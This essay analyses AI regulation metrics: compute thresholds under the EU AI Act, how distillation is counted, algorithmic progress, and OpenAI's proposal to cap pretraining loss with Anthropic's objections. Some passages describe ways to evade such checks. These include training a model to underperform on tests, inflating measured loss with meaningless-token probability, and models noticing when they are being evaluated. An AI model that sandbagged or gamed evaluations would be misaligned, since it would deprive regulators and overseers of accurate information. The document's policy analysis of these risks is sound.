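Expert advice on whether to count post-training compute changed quickly. In 2024, Heim and Koessler recommended counting only pretraining. They argued that fine-tuning adds little to the total and that developers repeat it too often to make constant remeasuring practical. They also cited estimates that post-training improvements can be worth 5 to 20 times as much training compute. By those estimates, a model trained with 10^24 FLOP could perform like one trained with 5 × 10^24 to 2 × 10^25 FLOP, a range that spans the EU threshold. A year later, Heim, Erben and other researchers recommended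 counting post-training by default.

Under their proposal, a computation counts if it directly updates the final model's parameters or creates training data specific to that model's current state. The second condition matters for systems like DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero, which learned the board game Go by playing against itself. Searching for each move took about 5.4 × 10^13 FLOP and training on it took about 10^11, so counting only parameter updates would have missed more than 99% of the computation.

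The proposal leaves out failed experiments and reusable synthetic data. Companies could also skip detailed tracking of operations that together make up less than 20% of the total compute, unless the regulator asked for it. Erben and colleagues set this allowance just above the typical error in compute estimates, but they acknowledge that a small amount of computation can matter a great deal. For example, the research institute AllenAI used about 5 × 10^20 FLOP to train a version of Llama 3.1 405B to prefer better answers. This was roughly 1/80,000 of the compute used in the original training, and it raised the average test score from 58.2 to 61.2.

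#### A distilled model, with and without its teacher

The choice of counting rule matters most for distillation, in which a smaller "student" model learns to imitate a larger "teacher". For each token of training text, the teacher supplies its probabilities for every possible next token. These carry more information than the single token that came next, so the student learns more from the same text.

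Suppose the teacher has 400 billion parameters and was itself trained on 15 trillion tokens. The student has 70 billion parameters and also trains on 15 trillion tokens, with the teacher's probabilities for all of them. Three computations went into the student:

- Training the student takes 6 × (70 × 10^9) × (15 × 10^12) = 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP.
- Running the teacher over the student's text takes 2 × (400 × 10^9) × (15 × 10^12) = 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP.
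- Training the teacher took 6 × (400 × 10^9) × (15 × 10^12) = 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP.

| What the total includes | Total | Above 10^25 FLOP? |
|---|---|---|
| Student's training only | 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP | No |
| Student's training and teacher's predictions | 1.83 × 10^25 FLOP | Yes |
| Both of these and the teacher's training | 5.43 × 10^25 FLOP | Yes |

Erben and colleagues would use the middle total, because they count the operations a teacher with fixed parameters uses to make predictions, but not those used to train it. By that total, the student would be above the threshold, although its own training used less than two thirds of 10^25 operations.

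The teacher could also write the 15 trillion tokens of text rather than supply probabilities for existing text. Producing each token still takes about 2 operations per teacher parameter, so the teacher's work is again about 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP. Erben and colleagues would treat the text as reusable synthetic data and exclude the compute used to generate it, so the student's total would return to 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP, below the threshold. Recital 111, however, explicitly includes synthetic data generation.

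The distinction is hard to defend here, because a company could store a fixed teacher's probabilities and use them to train several students, just as it could reuse the text. Erben and colleagues do say that distillation needs more specific rules. Counting the compute used to generate the text would also cause problems, because developers often generate many candidates and keep only the best. If the teacher wrote ten drafts for each one kept, its share would rise to 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP, even though the student trained on the same amount of text.

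### Objections to the threshold

Sara Hooker argues in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024) that the link between compute and capability is becoming less predictable and that smaller models often outperform larger ones. She adds that neither 10^25 nor 10^26 has a clear scientific justification, that data quality and better training methods also matter, and that a fixed threshold will soon be out of date.

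Erben and colleagues concede much of this. They want regulators to explain the figure and review it regularly. For small but capable models, they rely on the Commission's power to designate a model below the threshold. That is a good legal answer, but it works only if the Commission has evidence about models below the threshold, and the threshold exists largely so that the Commission does not have to examine them all.

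A 2025 essay by writers from Epoch AI and Google DeepMind raised a related problem. When EU officials drafted the Act, pretraining made up 90–99% of training compute, so counting pretraining captured nearly all of the compute used. Developers have since shifted more of the work to other models. DistilBERT, an early distilled language model, kept 97% of its teacher's performance with 40% fewer parameters, and training it took 3% as much compute as training the teacher. Generating synthetic data for Microsoft's phi-4, which the essay calls an extreme case, took about a quarter as much compute as pretraining the model.

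The usual compute totals also leave out the work of developing reward models, which are separate models that score a system's answers during reinforcement learning. A reward model's quality strongly affects what the system learns, and a developer may generate millions of answers to train one. The totals omit the compute used to build practice tasks and filter data as well.

The essay also describes improvements that need no further training. Anthropic's Claude Code gives a Claude model access to software tools and files, which makes it much more useful for programming without changing its training compute. Better accounting can include the compute used for reward models and teacher models, but it can't capture gains from tools added after training.

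Even so, the essay's writers see a use for compute in choosing which models to examine, and they expect the most advanced abilities to keep appearing among the models trained with the most compute. They recommend combining compute with capability tests, or regulating companies and applications instead of individual models. They disagree with Erben and colleagues mainly over how long compute will remain a good enough proxy.

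### How many models the threshold catches

Epoch AI had identified more than 30 models above 10^25 FLOP by June 2025. Erben and colleagues projected the cumulative number for three dates between August 2025 and August 2026, with uncertainty intervals that ranged from 25 to 2,007 models across the three dates. That range is too wide to help much in planning a regulator's workload, although the cumulative total can only rise. In April 2026, Bertuzzi reported that tens of models were likely to pass the threshold within months.

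The number of models matters because the Commission has few people to examine them. Its evaluation unit had 36 staff shortly before enforcement began, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). With 10 to 20 models, there would be two to four people for each. At the top of the projected range, each person would be responsible for more than 50 models.

Erben and colleagues recommend raising the threshold to 10^26 FLOP to limit it to the 10 to 20 leading models they want it to cover. They also recommend reviewing it twice a year and raising it as the largest training runs grow. They considered setting it automatically at one tenth of the largest known run, but were concerned that companies would time their disclosures to influence it. They advise against lowering the threshold to keep up with more efficient methods, because this would bring in many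 old models that nobody considers dangerous.

Their recommendation assumes that the most capable models will also be among those with the most training compute. That assumption looked safer in 2025 than it does now. Jared Kaplan of Anthropic has since written that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, used less than 10^26 FLOP. A threshold at that level would have left those models outside the presumption. The Commission could still have designated them, but would have had to choose them by some means other than training compute.

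### Measuring high-impact capabilities directly

The Joint Research Centre, the Commission's research service, published the study by Erben and colleagues in a collection of six reports on the Act. Another of the six, *A Proposal to Identify High Impact Capabilities of General-Purpose AI Models*, is part of the project's work on finding ways to classify models by capability instead of presuming it from compute. This approach is closer to Article 51, which allows evaluation with "indicators and benchmarks" as well as the presumption based on compute.

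Erben and colleagues describe one such approach, in which evaluators give each model a varied set of benchmarks and combine the results with principal component analysis. This statistical method finds the weighted sum of scores that best captures the differences between models. If models that do well in mathematics also tend to do well in programming and science, a single number can summarise much of the variation in their scores. A regulator could then compare a new model's score with those of the current leading models, as the definition of high-impact capabilities requires.

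In the distillation example, this would remove the argument about whether to count the teacher's compute, because the student would get the same score whether the company counted 6.3 × 10^24 or 5.43 × 10^25 FLOP.

Using benchmark scores has serious practical drawbacks. Scores vary with the wording of the prompt, and a poor result may only mean that the testers failed to bring out the model's ability. A developer trying to avoid regulation could train its model to underperform or submit a different version from the one it sells. Erben and colleagues suggest standard prompts and clear rules on versions and test dates. A combined score could also hide a dangerous strength in one field behind average results elsewhere, so a regulator would need separate tests for abilities such as designing pathogens.

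### Compute as a cap

Crossing 10^25 FLOP brings extra duties but does not make a model illegal. A stricter law or treaty could set a maximum and forbid any training run above it. As a way to slow AI development, such a cap has an advantage over a limit on capability. Developers know roughly how much compute a run will use before they start, and inspectors can look for the large clusters of chips it needs. A capability limit applies only once someone has built and tested a system. By then, the developer could already be using it internally, or a thief could have copied it. Developers also can't reliably predict which abilities a run will produce, so they might break a capability limit by accident.

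However, a cap on compute limits only one of the things that make models better. Ellis-Mohr and colleagues cite two- to sixfold yearly gains in efficiency. At those rates, after three years developers could train models under a fixed cap that would once have needed 8 to 216 times as much compute as the cap allows. Erben and colleagues warn that even ordinary thresholds push developers towards techniques that save compute, and a ban would push much harder. A cap on single runs would also still allow thousands of small experiments, which are one way developers find those techniques.

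A cap could therefore slow development for a while, especially where progress depends on very large training runs. To keep slowing it, governments would have to lower the cap repeatedly or also restrict research compute, and they would need capability tests to tell whether either measure was working. A cap at any level can't guarantee that systems won't gain a particular ability.

### A filter or a stage?

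The 10^25 threshold is still defensible as a filter. It is easy to apply, it gives the Commission some warning, and companies can contest it. Since missing a dangerous model is worse than examining a harmless one, there is good reason to keep the threshold low and reduce the workload in other ways, such as using a short set of capability tests to clear ordinary models quickly. Raising it to 10^26 would shorten the list but risk losing some of the models that most need attention. The filter also needs a clear rule for distillation, or companies will be able to choose whether a model falls above or below the threshold by changing how they transfer the teacher model's capabilities to it.

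The threshold works much less well as a marker of a capability stage. A model trained in 2023 with 2 × 10^25 FLOP stays above it indefinitely, while a newer, more capable model trained with 8 × 10^24 FLOP falls below it.

The legal definition of high-impact capabilities would not suit a stage scale even if compute tracked ability perfectly, because a stage scale needs fixed entry conditions. The definition covers capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models, so the standard rises whenever a better model appears. A system could meet it one year and fall short the next without losing any ability. A rising standard does suit a regulator who wants to watch the current leaders.

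## o1, GPT-4.5 and GPT-5: when more compute did not mean more capability

OpenAI's releases between May 2024 and August 2025 are a useful, though uncontrolled, test of the assumption behind compute thresholds, that the models with the most training compute will usually be the most capable. The company enlarged pretraining for GPT-4.5 but relied much more on reinforcement learning for o1 and GPT-5. Those two models scored higher than GPT-4.5, probably with less training compute.

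OpenAI has not published the training compute of these models, so the compute column below gives estimates by Epoch AI. The scores come from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025), which placed 179 models on one scale using results from 38 benchmarks.

| Model | Released | Training compute (Epoch AI's estimates) | Score (Ho and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | Starting point for o1 | 1.77 |
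| o1, high setting | December 2024 | Less than 10% above GPT-4o | 2.28 |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | Very likely more than GPT-5 | 2.09 |
| GPT-5, high setting | August 2025 | Very likely less than GPT-4.5 | 2.65 |

### From GPT-4o to GPT-5

o1 is a reasoning model, which writes out a long series of intermediate steps before it answers. The 2025 essay by writers from Epoch AI and Google DeepMind compares it with GPT-4o on two benchmarks. On GPQA Diamond, a set of PhD-level science questions, the score rose from 48% to 77%. On MATH Level 5, a set of hard mathematics problems, it rose from 50% to 95%, so o1 made a tenth as many mistakes. The extra training probably took less than 10% of GPT-4o's pretraining compute. That figure is a best guess, and so is the assumption that OpenAI built o1 from GPT-4o.

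The essay argues that the same compute would have achieved almost nothing if OpenAI had spent it on more pretraining. The scale in the table allows a rough check. Ho and colleagues estimate that doubling training compute raises a model's score by about 0.12 if the data and methods stay the same. Ten percent more compute would then add about 0.016, whereas o1 scored 0.51 above GPT-4o. To gain 0.51 from compute alone, OpenAI would have needed about 21 times as much. The estimated rate comes from Meta's Llama models and varies between generations, so the multiple could be anywhere from 13 to 70.

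OpenAI took the opposite approach with GPT-4.5, and many people found the result disappointing. Epoch AI's Josh You says in Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* that he believes OpenAI considered GPT-4.5 worse at coding than Claude 3.6 Sonnet, a smaller model from Anthropic.

GPT-5 followed six months later. Until then, OpenAI had trained each new GPT model with more compute than the one before, and with about 100 times more for each full version number. GPT-5 very likely broke this pattern by using less training compute than GPT-4.5, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025). The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that GPT-5 nevertheless outperforms GPT-4.5 on a range of benchmarks, including GPQA Diamond.

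These estimates cover only the final training run, which used less compute for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5. If they included experiments, GPT-5's total would probably be higher, because OpenAI's projected spending on compute for research and development grew from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025.

### Why reinforcement learning and longer answers paid off

In reinforcement learning of this kind, the model attempts problems whose answers a program can check, and training makes the reasoning that led to correct answers more likely. This improves problem-solving more directly than training the model to predict general text. It also took little compute at first because developers had done little of it.

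Epoch AI estimates that around September 2024, developers found methods that made tripling post-training compute at least as useful as tripling pretraining compute. Until then, pretraining had usually used 100 times as much compute as post-training, so tripling post-training compute would take 1% as much extra compute as tripling pretraining compute.

Epoch AI also estimates that the new methods let developers reach the same performance with about a tenth of the pretraining. In its example, a model's pretraining would cost $20 million instead of $200 million, with post-training still at $2 million. The tenfold saving is a rough figure from limited data, and it varies by benchmark.

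DeepSeek's R1-Zero is a cleaner case than o1 because we can compare the same model at the start and end of reinforcement learning. Its score on AIME 2024 rose from 10% to 71% over 8,000 steps, which used about one fifth as much compute as pretraining the base model.

Gains from so little compute could not last. According to estimates in the Epoch AI and DeepMind essay, compute for reasoning training was growing tenfold every three to five months, while pretraining compute was growing four- to fivefold a year. If post-training compute starts at 1% of pretraining compute and grows tenfold every four months, it catches up in about eight months. Tripling it from there doubles the compute needed for the whole training run.

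Reasoning models also write longer answers, which takes extra inference compute that does not count as training compute. The scores for o1 come from a setting that lets it reason at length, so they reflect both extra training and extra inference compute. The same model would score lower with a smaller inference budget, so a reasoning model's capability score needs to be reported with the budget used.

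### Did GPT-4.5 fall short?

Many researchers already suspected that pretraining was reaching its limits. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (Caputo, 2025) describes reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind were disappointed with their latest large training runs, and predictions that good training text would run out. GPT-4.5 seemed to confirm their suspicion.

There is a good case that GPT-4.5 performed about as well as scaling laws predict. It scored 0.32 above GPT-4o in the table, and its pretraining loss was lower, at about 0.876 against 0.904, according to figures from Kaplan in oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026). If a whole step in GPT version number stands for 100 times as much compute, the half step from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5 stands for ten times as much. The original GPT-4 of March 2023 scored 1.60, and at the rate Ho and colleagues estimate, a tenfold increase would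 raise that by 0.39 to 1.99. GPT-4.5 scored 2.09. The tenfold increase is only an assumption, but the result gives no sign that pretraining had stopped working.

The disappointment is easier to understand given how fast methods were improving. Ho and colleagues find that better methods raised leading models' scores by about 0.3 a year, even with no increase in compute. GPT-4.5 had ten times GPT-4's compute but lacked reasoning training. A model with the same compute and almost two years of such improvements would have scored about 2.6, close to GPT-5.

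OpenAI also had practical reasons to keep GPT-5 small. If GPT-5 had followed the old pattern, it would have needed about 10^27 FLOP. You estimates that this would have occupied around half of OpenAI's chips for three months, when the company also needed them to serve users and run experiments. Bob McGrew, formerly OpenAI's chief research officer, wrote that "pre-training isn't dead" and would pick up again once the cheaper gains from reasoning ran out. Epoch AI similarly forecast that GPT-6 would use more training compute than GPT-4.5.

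Comparing the four models can't show how much each factor contributed, because OpenAI changed several at once. Even if o1 and GPT-4o share a base model, they differ in post-training and length of reasoning. GPT-4.5 and GPT-5 differ in those ways and probably also in size, pretraining data and training methods. A proper test would give GPT-4.5 the same post-training as GPT-5 and allow both the same amount of inference compute. Whatever the cause, ranking GPT-4.5 and GPT-5 by training compute very likely puts them in the wrong order of capability.

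### Thousands of models compared

One company's releases might be unusual, but Zhang and colleagues, whose compute ceilings appeared earlier, used data on about 5,000 existing models and tested another 2,400 themselves. For each model, they recorded its score after post-training and the compute used to pretrain its base model. Many models share a base, and therefore the same pretraining compute, so any difference between their scores must come from what developers did after pretraining.

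Each ceiling is an S-shaped curve meant to lie above 98% of models, and the team checked it against models from the following period. On average, the share of later models under the curve differed from the intended 98% by 2.2 percentage points. A flat ceiling that ignored compute was off by 3.6 points. Accounting for compute clearly helps, but the flat ceiling does not do much worse on this measure.

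Pretraining compute predicted how well models could perform after post-training better than it predicted how well base models performed. Base models trained with more compute often scored lower than those trained with less, but the highest scores achievable after post-training rose much more consistently with compute.

The value of size also depended on the subject. Zhang and colleagues estimated the ceiling for models with 13 billion parameters at the earliest and latest dates in their data:

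| Benchmark | Earliest ceiling | Latest ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| MATH Level 5 (hard mathematics) | 3% | 94% |
| MMLU-Pro (a harder version of MMLU) | 15% | 52% |

Small models almost caught up in mathematics, but on MMLU-Pro, which depends more on knowledge, larger models kept a clear lead. Better methods may not explain all of the rise, because the comparison holds parameter count constant but not compute. Training a 13-billion-parameter model on 15 trillion tokens takes about 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP, more than ten times as much as training it on Chinchilla's 1.4 trillion.

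The team also found that three scores, each combining results from the six benchmarks, captured about 95% of the differences between models. Only the first rose clearly with compute, which suggests that compute tracks a model's general ability reasonably well but is only weakly related to its particular strengths.

Training compute and capability are also only loosely related among the leading models. In the two and a half years after GPT-4, the largest training runs grew about fivefold a year, but Epoch AI estimates that most state-of-the-art models used less than three times GPT-4's training compute. Transformer gives the example of xAI's Grok 4, which had more pretraining data than any earlier model but no marked advantage over GPT-5 or Claude Opus 4.

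### How fast methods improve

Researchers measure algorithmic progress by how much less compute developers need each year to reach the same capability. Ho and colleagues estimate this in two steps. They first compare models of different sizes within three generations of Llama. Each generation uses the same data and methods throughout, so the differences in score should come from compute. This gives the relation

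score = k × ln(compute) + b

where k averages 0.168 and b stands for the quality of the methods. They then use this k to work out b for leading models from other companies. It rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a fixed score fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about six, each year.

The estimate is very uncertain. The factor is five using only the first generation of Llama, four using only the second, and 20 using only Llama 3.1. Ho and colleagues distrust the Llama 3.1 result but found no strong reason to exclude it. Their full range runs from 1, meaning no progress, to 50.

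*Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), an earlier study that Ho also co-wrote, is the source of a widely used estimate of about threefold progress a year. It looked for a lasting change in pace and found a pronounced one only around 2017.

The choice of estimate matters a great deal for any fixed threshold. The table follows a capability that first takes 10^26 FLOP to reach:

| Yearly reduction in compute | Compute needed two years later | Time until it takes less than 10^25 FLOP |
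|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP | 3.3 years |
| 3 times | 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP | 2.1 years |
| 6 times | 2.8 × 10^24 FLOP | 1.3 years |
| 20 times | 2.5 × 10^23 FLOP | 0.8 years |

If the compute needed for the capability falls sixfold a year, developers could reach it with less compute than the EU's threshold after about 15 months. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) concludes that inspectors would have to monitor smaller and smaller amounts of compute, or monitor a great deal of it from the start.

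The table assumes that a better method saves the same proportion of compute at every scale. Ho and colleagues make this assumption because they lack the data to test it. Davidson (2026) explains why it may be wrong in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* In his example, which uses invented numbers, a technique might save only about 10% of compute at 10^20 FLOP but cut the requirement fourfold at 10^25. If many techniques work like this, small developers will benefit less than the table implies, because they train at scales where the savings are smaller.

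Researchers also disagree about whether progress has recently sped up, and why. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) found that Anthropic's AI capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR thinks AI's contribution to research is probably the main cause. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) gives the uncertainty range as 1.3 to 3 times (RSI is recursive self-improvement, or AI improving AI). Outsiders can't fully check the finding because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR considered most informative.

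The blogger nostalgebraist suggested a simpler explanation in November 2026. OpenAI's rate of progress had already roughly doubled in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models. Anthropic's models showed no such change until late 2025, so its acceleration might be the same gain from reinforcement learning, arriving later. If so, the speed-up would be a one-time gain, whereas gains from AI-assisted research could keep growing.

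If b rises twice as fast, the yearly saving in compute is squared, so a sixfold reduction becomes a 36-fold one.

### The training compute of Claude models

Outsiders estimated the compute behind Anthropic's models without figures from the company until 4 December 2026, when Kaplan disclosed that most of that year's Claude models had used less than 10^26 FLOP. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, clarified that the total includes reinforcement learning.

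McCandlish said that outsiders had generally overestimated Anthropic's training compute and that many recent gains had come from better algorithms, though compute remained important. 凤凰网's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reported that Anthropic had supported a threshold of 10^26 FLOP as a starting point in California's SB 53, but since June had recommended 10^25 for large developers. McCandlish expected the lower threshold to affect Anthropic more than most competitors because he believed the company trained its models more efficiently.

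The disclosure alarmed some people who had hoped to control AI development by monitoring large computing clusters. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) called it "really bad news" for most proposed international agreements that rely on such monitoring. One of these proposals, Plan A, would let developers publish their algorithms because it assumes inspectors could watch every cluster large enough to use them. If frontier models need less compute than the plan's designers thought, smaller clusters that inspectors don't watch might be enough.

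Vladimir Nesov replied that "most" leaves open the possibility that Anthropic's largest models used more than 10^26 FLOP. In his hypothetical example, Claude Fable 5.0 took 3 × 10^26 FLOP and newer methods cut the requirement to a third, so a developer would still need 10^26 FLOP to match it. Whether monitoring can work therefore depends on how much compute the most dangerous abilities require, but Anthropic gave no figures for individual models.

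Nesov also revised his own estimate of 3 × 10^26 FLOP for the Claude Opus 4 models. Errors like this also affect estimates of algorithmic progress. In Ho and colleagues' equation, overestimating a model's compute makes its methods look worse than they are. If outsiders have overestimated compute mainly for recent models, algorithmic progress has been faster than it appears from their figures.

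## OpenAI's proposal to set limits by pretraining loss, and Anthropic's reply

Pretraining loss measures a result of training, so more efficient training methods don't distort it the way they distort compute. For example, a new method might let a developer reach a loss of 0.80 with a third of the compute previously needed. Kaplan calls loss a far better measure of capability than total training compute. He and Pachocki disagree about whether loss should also be used to set limits on AI development.

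### Pachocki's proposal

Pachocki published the proposal on 22 November 2026 and based it on the link between prediction and compression. A program can use a language model to compress a file by giving short codes to likely tokens and long codes to unlikely ones. In the ideal scheme, a token with probability p gets a code of −log₂ p bits, so a token with probability 1/2 takes one bit and a token with probability 1/8 takes three. The average code length in bits is the loss divided by 0.693, the natural logarithm of 2, so a loss of 0.90 means about 1.3 bits per token.

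To shorten the codes further, the model has to learn subtler regularities in the text. Pachocki thinks this process produces the intelligence that other AI techniques only make use of. According to Weights & Biases' *OpenAI opens up about Pre-training GPT-4.5*, the GPT-4.5 team had already used the compression argument to explain why it relied on loss more than on benchmarks.

To support the proposal, OpenAI published the losses of 13 models on a fixed set of held-out code from its own codebase. The loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and about 0.91 for GPT-4, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, gives 0.761 for GPT-6.2 Astra and 0.732 for a model that OpenAI had not released by November.

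Pachocki writes that a model with a pretraining loss of about 0.76 started producing groundbreaking results in mathematics, and he expects "further transformative capabilities" at around 0.68–0.70. He doesn't know what they will be, and warns that developers may not be testing for them. He also expects that models will notice more often when they are being tested, and that the main methods of checking their alignment will work less well.

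He therefore proposes "common limits", based on perplexity and other measurements. Developers would agree on a first limit, with more to follow, and on something concrete they must achieve before anyone crosses it. His example of such an achievement is a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring, the practice of checking a model's written intermediate reasoning for signs of misbehaviour.

Loss has practical advantages for setting limits. It covers a broad range of abilities in one number, doesn't saturate as quickly as ordinary benchmarks, and might indicate abilities nobody has tested for. It is also available before reinforcement learning begins, so a developer can monitor it during pretraining and stop before it reaches the limit. Most capability tests need a model that has also been through post-training.

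### The faster fall in 2026

If OpenAI's recent trend continues, its models will enter the 0.68–0.70 window within months. METR's *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fits two straight lines to OpenAI's figures, leaving out the unreleased model. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast. 机器之心 reports METR's range for the speed-up as 4 to 10 times.

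Starting from the unreleased model's 0.732 in November 2026, OpenAI would reach 0.70 in about two and a half months and 0.68 in four months at the faster rate. At the earlier rate, reaching even 0.70 would take about a year and a half.

The bend may be less sharp than it looks, for several reasons. OpenAI acknowledges that the held-out dataset is small. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the curve's shape is an artefact of measurement. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), which reports his view, considers this possible but unlikely. Ord also points out that developers now train their models on more code, so a test on code could exaggerate general progress.

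In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov measured the loss of 19 models with downloadable weights on web text, code and a miscellaneous mixture, all written after the models' training data ended. Losses on the three correlated strongly, which makes a large distortion from code less likely but can't rule out one specific to OpenAI's own codebase.

Anthropic's loss curve is another check. Kaplan published it on 4 December, from Claude 1 to three internal models. Anthropic used its own data and units, so only the shapes of the two companies' curves are comparable. The yearly rates below follow from the losses and dates in 机器之心's account, except that they use November, when Anthropic released Fable 5.2, instead of the account's September date for that model:

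| Models compared | Period | Change in loss | Fall per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 1 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet | March 2023 to June 2024 | 0.313 to 0.279 | 0.027 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Mythos Preview | February 2025 to April 2026 | 0.279 to 0.250 | 0.025 |
| Mythos Preview to Fable 5.2 | April to November 2026 | 0.250 to 0.237 | 0.022 |
| Unreleased internal models | August to November 2026 | 0.238 to 0.225 | 0.052 |

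These figures show a fairly steady decline for Anthropic, with a flat stretch between June 2024 and February 2025, rather than the sharp downward turn in 2026 that 机器之心 describes. With the September date, the fall to Fable 5.2 would be about 0.031 a year, slightly faster than before. None of the changes is close to OpenAI's sevenfold one. Only the internal models' 0.052 stands out clearly, and three models over three months are weak evidence of a trend.

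The companies look more alike over a longer period. Between mid-2024 and November 2026, each company's lowest loss fell by about 19%. This is consistent with OpenAI concentrating on reasoning for a while and then making its pretraining gains quickly. Don't Worry About the Vase notes that GPT-5.2 had almost the same loss as GPT-4, which was nearly three years older, and that the steady improvement began with GPT-5.3.

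OpenAI's curve alone can't show whether the gains came from larger training runs or better methods. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, would like to see the same losses plotted against training compute, which would help separate the two.

Capability scores and pretraining loss began improving faster at different times. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* finds that several capability measures sped up around the arrival of reasoning models in 2024. OpenAI's loss was almost flat then. In 2026 the loss began to fall much faster, but METR saw no speed-up of similar size in the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score.

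### Comparing losses between companies

A shared limit needs a shared unit, and loss per token is not one. Suppose two models compress the same 8,000-byte file equally well but use different tokenizers:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Bytes per token | 4 | 3.2 |
| Tokens in the file | 2,000 | 2,500 |
| Total loss on the file | 1,800 | 1,800 |
| Loss per token | 0.90 | 0.72 |
| Loss per byte | 0.225 | 0.225 |

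With a limit of 0.70 per token, model B would seem to be almost there and model A a long way off. Dividing by bytes removes the difference. (The result matches the loss of Anthropic's latest internal model only by coincidence.)

On the day of Pachocki's post, Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, objected that Anthropic's tokenizer produces many more tokens per word than OpenAI's, so an uncorrected limit would make Anthropic's models look much closer to the threshold. A developer could also easily evade an uncorrected limit by adopting longer tokens. With five bytes per token, the same compression would give a loss of 1.125 per token, which is further from the limit.

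Yo Shavit, Boaz Barak and Joshua Achiam of OpenAI replied that the adjustment is not hard and that the company had not proposed a specific rule. Ivanov made such a correction for all 19 models, so they are right that the problem is solvable. But OpenAI's own curve may need the correction too. Don't Worry About the Vase mentions a concern that the figures don't correct for the new tokenizer introduced with GPT-4o. If its tokens were 5% longer on this code, a 5% improvement in compression between GPT-4 and GPT-4o would not show up in the loss per token.

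Developers would also have to agree on the test text. If everyone had it, it could end up in someone's training data, and if one company kept it private, outsiders couldn't check the results. An independent auditor could hold the text and run every company's model on it.

Pachocki acknowledges that loss depends on the data and tokenizer, and adds that nobody knows the lowest loss a model could reach. The significance of a given improvement depends on this minimum. OpenAI's loss fell by 0.029 between GPT-6.2 Astra and the unreleased model. If the minimum on this code were 0.50, that fall would have removed 11% of the loss above it. If the minimum were 0.65, the same fall would have removed 26%, and no model could ever reach a limit set at 0.64.

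### Reinforcement learning and the missing gains

Kaplan's first objection is that loss misses most of what reinforcement learning adds. His evidence pairs each model's loss with its score on Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch index. 机器之心 and Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, report the same pattern:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
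| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |

A loss limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the more capable model. Anthropic's recent models include a smaller reversal, in which Claude Opus 5.5 has a higher loss than the internal model from August (0.243 against 0.238) but also a slightly higher capability score (177.4 against 175.8).

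Kaplan concludes that loss tends to give a lower bound on capability but no upper bound. A very low loss is good evidence that a model will be strong after ordinary post-training, but a model with a high loss may also become strong through intensive reinforcement learning. The missing upper bound is the more serious problem for a safety limit.

Loss measures only how well a model predicts existing text, and Pachocki points out that chain-of-thought reasoning does not lower a model's perplexity. The gap between loss and score is therefore not a mistake in OpenAI's measurements.

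### Manipulating the loss

A developer could also make its loss look worse without weakening the finished model, and Kaplan gives several ways to do this. The developer could change how it shrinks the weight updates near the end of pretraining. It could train partly on a different objective, such as one used for text diffusion, in which a model refines a whole passage instead of predicting one token at a time. Or it could let the format of the test text differ from that of the training data.

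A cruder trick would raise the loss while changing the model very little. A developer could train a model with a loss of 0.66 to put 5% of its probability on meaningless tokens at every position. Every sensible token would then have 95% of its former probability, which adds −ln 0.95, or about 0.05, to the loss. The measured loss rises to 0.71, which keeps the model on the permitted side of a limit at 0.70. The model still ranks the sensible tokens in the same order, and the developer can filter out the meaningless ones. An auditor would probably notice this trick, but an unusual training schedule is harder to challenge because the developer could have an honest reason for it.

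Ivanov gives the extreme example of a model that never outputs the letter Z. It gives Z a probability of zero, so its loss is infinite on any text containing a Z, but it could be arbitrarily capable otherwise.

Davidmanheim thinks pretraining loss is harder to distort than most plausible alternatives, unless a developer deliberately sabotages its results on a known dataset. Kaplan argues that loss is easier to distort because customers don't pay for low pretraining loss, so a developer loses almost nothing by making it worse. To lower a capability score, the developer would have to sell a worse product or misreport the results, which auditors are more likely to catch.

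Kaplan's argument is convincing if the limit is binding, because a developer would then benefit from a high loss. It is weaker against voluntary publication, because a company that faces no limit has little reason to look worse than it is.

### Could a limit make training riskier?

If a limit covered only pretraining, developers would have a strong reason to focus on reinforcement learning. Kaplan expects them to combine smaller, cheaper base models with very intensive reinforcement learning. They might also move next-token prediction into the later phase, where the limit would not apply.

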